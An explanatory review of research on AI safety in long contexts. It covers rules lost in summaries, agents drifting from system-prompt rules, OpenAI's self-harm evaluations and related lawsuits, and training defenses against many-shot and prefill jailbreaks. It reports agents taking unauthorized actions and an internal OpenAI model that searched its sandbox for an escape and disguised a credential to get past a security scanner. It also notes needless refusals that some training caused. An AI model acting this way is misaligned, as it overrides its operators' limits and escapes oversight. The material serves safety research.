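Researchers at Tencent compared summaries that kept the rules with summaries that dropped them. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, gave five models ordinary jobs, such as restoring a faulty service, in which a tool for an unauthorized shortcut became available partway through. The permitted route always remained open. These are the results for four jobs, with 100 runs in each row:

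| What the agent could see | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary that kept the rules | 0% |
| Summary that omitted the rules | 87% |

Shortening the history did no harm as long as the rules stayed in it. The 87% is not an estimate of how often compaction leads to violations, because the researchers removed the rules on purpose and picked jobs that had produced many violations. Across a wider set of ten jobs, the figure was 62%, and it again fell to zero when the agents could see the original rules. In an earlier experiment with six other jobs, however, agents with intact rules took an unauthorized action in 9% of the runs where one was possible.

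#### How often summaries drop rules

Estimates of how many rules survive ordinary compaction differ widely. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summarizers and other compression methods they tested kept an average of 17% of them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that 81% of users' instructions in 44 real coding sessions survived the next summary.

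The studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues used mainly open models and added rules to existing histories, many of which they had built by joining separate conversations on similar topics. Some instructions in the coding sessions described the product, which a summary of the work could hardly leave out. Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

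Repeated compaction makes this worse. Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. They explicitly asked for summaries to include any constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a dropped rule rarely comes back. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

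An operator who looks only at results could miss the loss of a rule. Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the frequency of compaction, because the agents could reread their own files to see what they had built, but they could not recover the rules this way. A missing rule does not explain every violation. When agents cheated in these runs, they began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in view. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause the loss, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to write the rule into its summary.

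### Pinning the rules

The obvious remedy is to keep rules out of the material that gets summarized. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the software stores the rules separately and inserts them word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when they had the full history, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

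Some agent software already protects part of the context this way, by leaving the system message untouched. In Chen's tests, violations of rules placed there did not increase after compaction. Violations of the same rules rose by 50 points when the rules arrived as a user's instruction, 45 when they came from the agent's stored memory and 33 when they came from a tool. Operators can therefore protect their own rules fairly easily by putting them in the system message, but a user who says "ask me first" halfway through a session usually has no access to it.

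In those cases, the software has to recognize a rule when it appears. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing instruction into a list, which the software attached to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the inserted rules. When agents had to choose between two answers, one of which followed the rule, they chose correctly about 54% of the time with an ordinary summary and 93% to 96% with the list. The small model read only user messages, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a file.

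Pinning doesn't help when an agent breaks a rule that is still in its context. The trading agents that drifted, for example, had their goal in the system prompt the whole time.

### Organizational rules and trained norms

Behavior that a model learned in training should survive compaction. Chen's nine tasks allow a rough test, because five of the rules were arbitrary company policies and four matched things that models often refuse to do anyway. The table gives the rise in violations after compaction, averaged over the seven models:

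| Rule | Kind | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Organizational | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Organizational | 62 |
| Don't send status reports by email | Organizational | 43 |
| Spend no more than $100 | Organizational | 43 |
| Deploy only in the approved region | Organizational | 33 |
| Don't delete production data | Trained norm | 14 |
| Don't read a private login key | Trained norm | 10 |
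| Don't disclose a customer's Social Security number | Trained norm | 0 |
| Don't switch off audit logging | Trained norm | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for the organizational rules and 6 for the trained norms. Losing the written rule made little difference for the trained norms because it was largely redundant, but the models had no reason besides the written rule to avoid sending an email in Spanish. Summaries may also have kept the security rules more often because those rules looked more important, which would explain part of the gap.

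This is good evidence that trained behavior survives the deletion of text. It is much weaker evidence that trained behavior survives a long context, because Chen's runs were short and did not put pressure on the trained behavior itself, as a harmful request after 200 examples of compliance does. Some models still deleted production data or read the key once the rule was gone, so an operator who leaves out a rule on the assumption that training covers it takes a real risk.

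Training can't replace most organizational rules. With the rules removed from their summaries, the agents in Tencent's tests rolled back a live system without approval in all 25 runs of that job. Rolling back a faulty release is often right, and it was wrong here only because the release owner had not agreed. The agents could not have learned that from any amount of general training. They were more careful about granting privileged access, which they did without authorization in 20% of runs, and about permanently deleting records (28%). General caution may have helped in those cases, but it did not stop them from disabling accounts in 80% of runs.

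#### When training works against the prompt

Trained values can also cause an agent to break a rule that is still in its context. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a system prompt rule that favored one value over another. For example, under an authorized data agreement, the rule might require the agent to pass on user records without anonymizing them, or require the opposite. The code included comments with arguments against whichever rule the agent had. If the agents were only persuadable, they should have drifted from either version of the rule about equally.

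GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted mostly toward anonymizing records. Both often started doing so against their instructions, but almost never stopped when the rule required it. GPT-5 mini drifted similarly toward security. When the rule told it to skip a security check for speed, it obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. A separate model that read the transcripts judged these violations deliberate.

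GPT-5 mini broke the rule against anonymizing almost every time when the comments were present, but followed it when they were absent. The drift seems to have needed both a value from training and text that appealed to it. This is consistent with the original trading simulation, where messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or the avoidance of harm than when they bluntly demanded a change.

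Saebo and colleagues list accumulated context as one cause of the violations, because violations tended to rise from task to task. They randomized the order of the tasks, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the trend. But each task also brought new comments and left more of the agent's own code in the history. An agent that had anonymized records in three files had three examples to copy in the fourth. The rise could come from repeated arguments in the comments or from the agent imitating its earlier code, and the experiment provides no evidence that length itself caused it.

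Agents don't always follow their trained values, either. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy and told the user that it was exporting records without anonymization to preserve data for machine learning. In the emergency-room simulation, the prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the prompt, even though trained values might be expected to favor the sickest. The exceptions were the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

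## What developers report from systems in use

Researchers designed the conversations and agent runs described so far, but developers can also see what happens when people use a model for their own purposes, sometimes for months. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards had proved less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, and that as an exchange grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

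This admission concerns trained behavior, because OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with support. The post also describes a separate fault in the classifiers meant to block harmful answers, which sometimes underestimate how serious the content is. A harmful answer late in a conversation reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifiers fail to block it. *LongGuard* found that such classifiers miss more harmful content as inputs get longer, but OpenAI did not link its own classifiers' errors to length.

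OpenAI gave no failure rate and no length at which the decline begins. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether the model gets worse in long conversations or just has more chances to fail. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to 1% of messages about self-harm, however long the conversation. It will fail at least once in about 2% of conversations with two such messages and about 63% of conversations with a hundred. Long conversations would contain a failure far more often, even though the training held up equally well throughout. People in a severe crisis may also write more and ask for different things than people who mention a bad day. To show erosion, OpenAI would have to compare the model's answers to the same message early and late in a conversation.

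### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published its statement on August 26, 2025, the day the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Adam, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. The statement mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" but does not name Adam, so OpenAI's admission is general and doesn't establish what happened in his conversations.

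The parents amended their complaint in October, and the new version offers an alternative explanation to erosion. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary written from the plaintiffs' side, OpenAI's guidelines originally called for ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. The parents allege that in May 2024 OpenAI told the model to stay in such conversations without encouraging self-harm, and that in February 2025 it weakened the rule against encouragement to an instruction to take care. If they are right, and if the guidelines shaped the model's training, some of the behavior they object to was what OpenAI had asked for. That behavior should then also appear in short conversations and have become more common after each change. Erosion would make answers worse as each conversation went on, whatever the date. Both could have happened, and the summary also cites OpenAI's admission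 in support of the parents' case.

According to the same summary, Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to 300 a day in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. These figures don't show how long any context was, because 300 messages a day could come from thirty short conversations or from one very long one, which alone would test the model's behavior in a long context.

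OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer in court, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company states that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors from years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December 17 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what would become public.

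More than 100 referrals to help are compatible with erosion, since OpenAI's own example begins with a correct referral. Whether they point to erosion depends on when they occurred. If the plaintiffs' daily figures are monthly averages, about 1,200 chats between the start of March and Adam's death contained self-harm language. A hundred referrals could have been spread evenly over his use of ChatGPT or come mostly at the beginning. The transcripts could show which, though a decline in referrals over several months might still come from the new guidelines or from changes in what Adam wrote.

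The case is now part of a larger proceeding. A San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits to be coordinated in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December 1. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make it subject to strict product liability, or a service, as OpenAI argues. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, also dated December 1, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The two accounts of Adam's death therefore remain claims by the parties.

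### OpenAI's tests of long conversations

OpenAI published its first figure for long conversations in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a set of difficult long conversations, built from real-world scenarios chosen because models were likely to fail in them.

The announcement's text does not give the length of the conversations or an earlier model's score. According to a chart caption, the October version of GPT-5 was safer on requests for self-harm instructions and its safety held up better over long conversations, which implies that an earlier version declined more. The most useful comparison would be with the same requests in short conversations. If the October version handled 99% of those safely, a long history lowered its score by up to four points, and if it handled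 95%, the history may not have lowered it at all.

On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored the October version at 91%, up from 77% for the previous one. Scores on long conversations were higher, but this doesn't show that length helps, because the sets contain different cases and OpenAI may have scored them by different standards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives more detail on how the company tests sensitive conversations before release. The tests are typically very long, and the earlier turns contain bad answers from past models. A new model therefore has to continue a conversation in which the assistant has already misbehaved, much as the trading agents did when they took over from GPT-4o mini. This is a demanding test of whether a model can recover, but it combines length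 with examples of bad behavior, so either could cause a failure. The test may also differ from real use, if the new model would never have given the earlier answers.

The scores are hard to follow over time as well. OpenAI published results for the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant twice, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on October 27 and again in the GPT-5.1 document on November 12. These are the percentages of responses that did not violate its policies:

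| Test | August version, first report | August version, second report | October version, first report | October version, second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3 | 25.1 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 68.8 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4 | 89.3 | 93.3 | 89.3 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 94.3 |

The August version's score on emotional reliance differs by 18 points between two reports published 16 days apart. On stated intent to self-harm, the October version scores almost 6 points better than its predecessor in the first report and no better in the second. OpenAI had warned that its newest tests might change, and changes in the tests or their scoring probably explain the differences. A change of a few points from one report to the next therefore means little, but both reports show very large gains on mental health and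 emotional reliance.

#### From test scores to real use

OpenAI chose the test cases because its models did badly on them, and it states that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For GPT-5.1, it also ran A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions of a model. The two methods sometimes gave different results. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly below its predecessor on the test cases (78.5% against 81.2%) but did better with real users, a result OpenAI reported with high statistical confidence. Most of the other A/B results were inconclusive because bad responses are rare and the groups were fairly small.

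Relevant conversations are also hard to find because they are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would find 450 of the 500 real cases, along with about 1,000 false alarms. More than two-thirds of the flagged messages would be irrelevant. A small change in the detector could then change an estimated failure rate considerably, even if the model stayed the same. The clinicians who rated responses also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which adds further uncertainty.

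The number of people affected could still be large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations.

OpenAI did not report how often ChatGPT's responses fall short of its standards on suicide and self-harm. It estimated that such responses had become 65% less common, but that could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of other changes. OpenAI had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and reminding users to take breaks. If a safer model takes over halfway through a conversation, the answers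 may improve even if the original model's safety training is still eroding.

### Warning signs spread over many messages

In May 2026 OpenAI reported progress in handling conversations where the danger becomes clear only gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests in which an earlier part of a conversation changes the meaning of a later request. A question that looks ordinary alone may call for a refusal if the user has already hinted at a plan to hurt someone.

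OpenAI reported that after new training and changes to its policies, "safe-response performance" in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It did not give the rates before and after or the lengths of the conversations. A 50% gain could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, and at 30% the model would still fail in most cases. It could also mean a rise of 50 percentage points.

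The missing starting rates do have a ceiling, because no model can respond safely more than 100% of the time. If a rate rose by half, it was at most 67% to begin with. The table applies the same reasoning to all four gains that OpenAI reported, including two from tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations:

| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible starting rate, if the gain is relative | Highest possible starting rate, if the gain is in percentage points |
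|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

Before the update, the model gave the intended response in no more than about two-thirds of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported over 95% for long conversations. The models and test cases differed, so both figures can be correct, but the earlier tests clearly did not cover every kind of long conversation in which ChatGPT could fail.

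The kind of failure also differs. In OpenAI's example from August 2025, the model recognized the danger at first but later gave in. In the May 2026 tests, models had to connect a request with earlier hints, and those that failed may never have recognized the danger. These tests are closer to the experiments by Fu and colleagues, in which models were far less safe when they had to infer a harmful aim from several passages.

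#### Safety summaries

A new conversation normally begins without the text of earlier ones, so a model can miss warning signs even when every context is short. To address this, OpenAI uses safety summaries, which are brief factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT receives them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalization. Mental health specialists advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long it should remain relevant. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the summaries, for example by withholding details or trying to calm the situation.

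The summary is meant to preserve the kind of crucial line that summaries left out in the agents' compaction failures. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, showed the gains of 39% and 52% in the table. OpenAI had changed both the training and the information the model received, so these gains don't measure the effect of the notes alone.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a false note could make ChatGPT suspicious of a harmless user or lead it to miss a real danger. An average of 4.34 could reflect many trivial errors or a few serious ones. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. This is reassuring about everyday quality, but it provides little evidence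 about the rare users whose notes are wrong.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Agents can work for hours without a person reading each step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes its staff's use of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. It also did things that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed, and the company suspended access to it.

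In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post results only to an internal Slack channel, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for submitting them to a public website. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then published the result. In another incident, it tried to obtain other participants' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked a login credential, the model disguised the credential and stated in its messages and its reasoning that it did so to get past the scanner.

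OpenAI attributes the behavior mainly to persistence. Its earlier models usually stopped at such barriers and returned to the user, while this one kept trying. This difference between models could exist from the start of a run. Erosion would mean that the model respected a barrier early in a run and ignored the same barrier later, but OpenAI did not report a comparison of early and late behavior. As with the conversations about self-harm, a small constant risk per attempt is enough to make failures common over hundreds of attempts.

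The scanner incident fits persistence better than forgetting, because the model knew about the control and described how it was getting around it. The publication is harder to classify, because the model may have lost track of the instruction to use only Slack, or it may have weighed two conflicting instructions and chosen the wrong one. Forgetting is plausible, since OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, a problem it then reduced with further training. But this is evidence about rules given in context, and neither incident shows that a refusal learned in training had weakened. Training for long tasks may itself have made the model less willing to stop.

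A short test would have missed the problem, because the model took about an hour to find a way out of the sandbox. Earlier models had also stopped trying too soon to reveal the weakness. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations should match the length of real runs as well as their content, and it built new ones from the incidents.

OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole run, since a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the internal network without a good reason. The replays are only a rough test because, due to randomness,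 the model did not always attempt the same misbehavior again. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks, though that covers only monitored use by its own staff.

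## Experiments that change the training

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models, where researchers can change the prompt but not the training. Retraining a model and repeating the test checks the proposed causes more directly, because different causes should lead to different results.

- If safety data merely left out long contexts, adding some long examples should restore refusals, even at lengths that the new examples don't reach.
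- If in-context learning competes with safety training, new examples should delay the failure. An attacker would need more harmful examples, but each one would still make a harmful answer more likely.
- If attention is the limit, new data should help little, because a model can't refuse what it barely registers.

The prediction about attention is the least definite of the three. Training can change what a model attends to, and *LongGuard* found that fine-tuning guardrail models made certain attention heads concentrate more on harmful passages. An improvement from training on new data therefore doesn't rule out an attention problem.

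### Adding long safety examples

The *LongSafety* training set by Huang and colleagues has about 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Each pairs a long context and a question with a safe answer. They fine-tuned six open models for 1,000 steps of eight examples, so each model saw less than half of the set, and capped inputs at 32,000 tokens. They then used their multiple-choice benchmark, LongSafetyBench, which includes some kinds of task that the training set lacks. For short prompts they used SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful requests strengthened with attack techniques. These are the changes in safety scores, in percentage points:

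| Model | Long test, 32,000 tokens | Tasks in the training set | Tasks not in the training set | Long test, 128,000 tokens | Short attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.4 | +0.5 | +12.0 | +1.4 | +21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.4 | −4.3 | +8.6 | +8.4 | +33.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +15.1 | +3.2 | +23.0 | +15.0 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +6.0 | +4.2 | +7.3 | +8.2 | +34.6 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | +6.3 | +2.0 | +9.2 | +5.6 | +19.1 |
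| InternLM3 8B | +7.9 | +2.5 | +11.5 | +7.5 | +36.3 |

The average gain was the same at 128,000 tokens as at 32,000, as the missing-data explanation predicts, but the higher limit may have changed few of the test questions. Training also fell far short of restoring safety, with the models choosing the safe reply on only 43% to 67% of questions at 32,000 tokens.

The rest of the table fits the missing-data explanation less well. Scores rose by about 12 points on tasks that were absent from the training set and by about one point on tasks that were in it. If the models had only needed examples, the tasks in the training set should have improved more. The largest gains also came on short attacks. The tests differ in difficulty and scale, so these comparisons are rough. Still, the training seems to have made the models more cautious in general instead of filling a gap at long lengths.

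The control with short versions of the same questions supports the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.2% on the long test before training, 50.4% after training on the short versions and 54.5% after training on the full ones. Qwen2.5 7B scored 51.4%, 59.1% and 63.7%. Huang and colleagues mixed ordinary long-context data into both training sets for this comparison. In both models, training on the short versions produced more than 60% of the gain from training on the full ones.

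The long contexts in the training data made more of a difference against short attacks. Llama's score on SALAD-Bench rose from 5.9% to 13.8% after training on the short versions and to 33.7% after training on the full ones. Many jailbreaks surround a harmful request with misleading text, so training a model to answer safely amid other material may also help it resist them.

### Fine-tuning against many-shot prompts

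Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model against many-shot attacks. The attacks then needed more examples to work, but each doubling of the number of examples still strengthened them about as much as before. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 training examples. Some were many-shot prompts that contained 8 to 65 harmful answers or insults and ended with a refusal or a polite reply. Half of these prompts used the standard markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The other half used invented markers, as an attacker would have to if the model's host stripped the standard ones from user input. The remaining training examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, added to protect the model's ability to converse and learn in context.

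Ackerman and Panickssery measured how the loss on a harmful answer changed as the number of shots grew. On logarithmic scales, a negative slope means that more examples make the harmful answer more likely. These are the slopes for prompts with invented markers:

| Source of the examples | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, from a source used in training | −0.022 | −0.013 |
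| Harmful answers, from a second source | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| Harmful answers, from a third source | −0.007 | 0.001 |
| Insults, from a source used in training | −0.013 | 0.005 |

Fine-tuning eliminated the downward slope in three of the four sets and reduced it by about 40% in the other. It also improved the model's answers. At the longest lengths, with standard markers, a judge model rated 56%, 71% and 79% of the original model's answers appropriate on the three harmful sets, and only 4% on insults. After fine-tuning, at least 96% were appropriate in every set.

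Ackerman and Panickssery's result counts against the claim that new data can only delay the failure. They attribute it to the prompts that contained invented markers, because without those prompts the model did not generalize beyond its training set. They also trained on up to 49 shots of harmful answers and tested on up to 48, while Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots. The result shows that fine-tuning can protect a model at the lengths it covers, but they didn't test longer prompts.

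For the set where a slope remained, the paper projects that harmful answers would return at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. It describes this as four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens, but Meta had extended Llama 3.1's window to 128,000. The projected failure is therefore well within the actual window, and the fine-tuning may only have delayed it for this set.

### Training on whole conversations

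Other researchers have added turns instead of tokens. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, compared training on single exchanges with training on conversations of up to ten turns, using a small Qwen model that reads images and text. They then scored its safety in other conversations of up to ten turns:

| Training | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
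| Single exchanges | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Whole conversations | 41.6% | 55.5% |

The untrained model scored 12.6%. Safety learned from single exchanges carried over only partly to multi-turn conversations, and reinforcement learning on single exchanges made the result worse. However, a six-turn conversation contains six answers to learn from, so some of the advantage of training on these conversations could come from the amount of training. The test conversations were no longer than the training ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the safety training holds at greater lengths.

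Hu and colleagues also report that their method moved failures to later turns. The competition account predicts a similar delay, but a lower risk that stayed constant across turns would also cause one. If the chance of failure on each turn fell from 20% to 5%, half of all conversations would have failed by the 14th turn instead of the 4th, even if conversation length did not raise the risk.

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a target model against each other over three iterations, in conversations of at most five rounds. They scored the target's answers partly by how the conversation ended, so an answer that looked harmless but led to harm later in the conversation scored badly. The attacker's success rate against Zephyr 7B fell from 74.5% to 23.5%. The success rates of two multi-turn attacks not used in training also fell, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from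 57.5% to 19.5%. Harmful answers on BeaverTails, a test of single requests, fell from 24.5% to 11.5%.

In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also corrected the model's answers at risky earlier turns, before it had said anything harmful. On Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, cut the success rate of one multi-turn attack from 57.0% to 38.5%, while MUSE cut it to 14.5%. The difference was smaller against the researchers' own attack, whose success rate fell from 78.5% to 54.5% with ordinary training and to 47.5% with MUSE.

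Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, retrained these methods on identical data and compared them with their own. The table gives the average share of safe answers on five tests and the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model refused, in percent:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, safe answers | Llama 3.1 8B, needless refusals | Qwen3 8B, safe answers | Qwen3 8B, needless refusals |
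|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.9 | 10.0 | 46.1 | 7.2 |
| Ordinary preference training | 69.4 | 10.4 | 80.2 | 26.0 |
| MTSA | 69.2 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 38.4 |
| MUSE | 67.2 | 8.4 | 85.7 | 20.4 |
| ShallowDefend, rule-based reward | 90.4 | 20.4 | 93.4 | 26.4 |

When trained on the same data, MTSA and MUSE did no better than ordinary preference training on Llama and only about five points better on Qwen. Much of the benefit reported in the original papers may therefore have come from simply including multi-turn examples, which fits the missing-data explanation. However, Ma and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the original developers might have got better results.

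Training on conversations also gave some protection against many-shot prompts. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues with 32 harmful examples, MTSA cut the attack success rate on HarmBench by more than half, to 28.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. MUSE achieved slightly lower rates on both models. The researchers did not report how these rates changed with the number of examples, so the training may have made attack success rise more slowly as examples were added, or it may only have increased the number of examples an attack needs.

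None of this is strong evidence about context length itself, because five or ten turns are a short context. Attackers can also recover much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks by varying a single-turn attack, according to earlier work cited in *TRACE* (2026).

### Remembering instructions on long runs

OpenAI's July 2026 report on its internal long-running model gives the only result from a leading developer on runs of realistic length. After finding that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, the company trained them to remember better, and the resulting model "remained aligned through longer rollouts."

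OpenAI published no figures for this result, including the length of the runs and the failure rates before and after the training, and it did not say how it measured memory. A model that stays aligned for longer may still fail eventually, so OpenAI's wording leaves open whether the training prevents failures or only delays them.

The finding still counts against the strongest version of the attention account, in which training can't improve a model's ability to use distant text. It also suggests that some misbehavior on long runs came from models losing track of instructions, not from weaker trained values. Pinning rules in the context addresses part of the same problem without retraining.

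### Depth within an answer

Safety training can also be shallow in another sense. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the pretrained models behind them. They gave both a harmful request and part of a harmful answer, then measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

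*D*(*k*) = Σᵥ *P*(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) · log [*P*(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) / *Q*(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎)]

- *P* is the chat model's probability for a token and *Q* is the pretrained model's.
- *x* is the request and *y*₍<ₖ₎ is the answer before position *k*.
- The sum runs over every token *v* that could come next.

The divergence was large for the first few tokens of the answer and much smaller afterward, so safety training had mainly taught the models to begin with a refusal. Even the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, did so for only 2.1% when the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat version refused almost all requests by default, but gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when they supplied 40.

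An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training brings the first token of a harmful answer close to zero probability, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if the model would be certain to complete it once that token appeared. Training then tends to change little in the rest of the answer.

To test deeper training, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained it to refuse immediately half the time and after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also included ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five supplied tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

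In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training on examples in a staged order suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did at positions 20 to 100 of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models deep into a harmful answer still have an internal signal that it is harmful, even though they keep writing it. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the marker that opens an assistant's turn.

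Depth within an answer is different from depth within a context. A reply that follows 100,000 tokens of conversation still has a first token, and a model with shallow safety training can still refuse there. Shallow training makes that opening more important, because if a long context leads the model to start complying, it is unlikely to refuse later in the answer. Ma and colleagues explain multi-turn attacks this way, but they don't explain why some long contexts change the opening and others don't. Qi and colleagues did not test long contexts, and their recovery examples contained at most 100 tokens of harmful text, compared with tens of thousands in a long many-shot prompt.

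In ShallowDefend, the model uses its early tokens to write a short assessment of the user's intent and a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. In the rule-based version, reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision on the last turn. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe every time, even before training. In a version that used a judge model for the reward, removing the decision line made Llama less safe against human-written attacks than it had been with no extra training. The opening of an answer seems to control the rest, but with the rule-based version, Llama still gave harmful answers to 41.5% of the human-written attacks and Qwen to 24.8%.

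### Needless refusals and lost abilities

Some of these safety gains came with more needless refusals. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, ShallowDefend doubled Llama's needless refusals, and MTSA raised Qwen's from 7.2% to 38.4%. The effect depends heavily on the data and setup. MUSE slightly lowered Llama's needless refusals in those tests, but roughly tripled them in the tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. The original MTSA paper reports a 5.62% increase in needless refusals in its text, but its table shows Zephyr's rate on XSTest falling from 28.3% to 23.1%.

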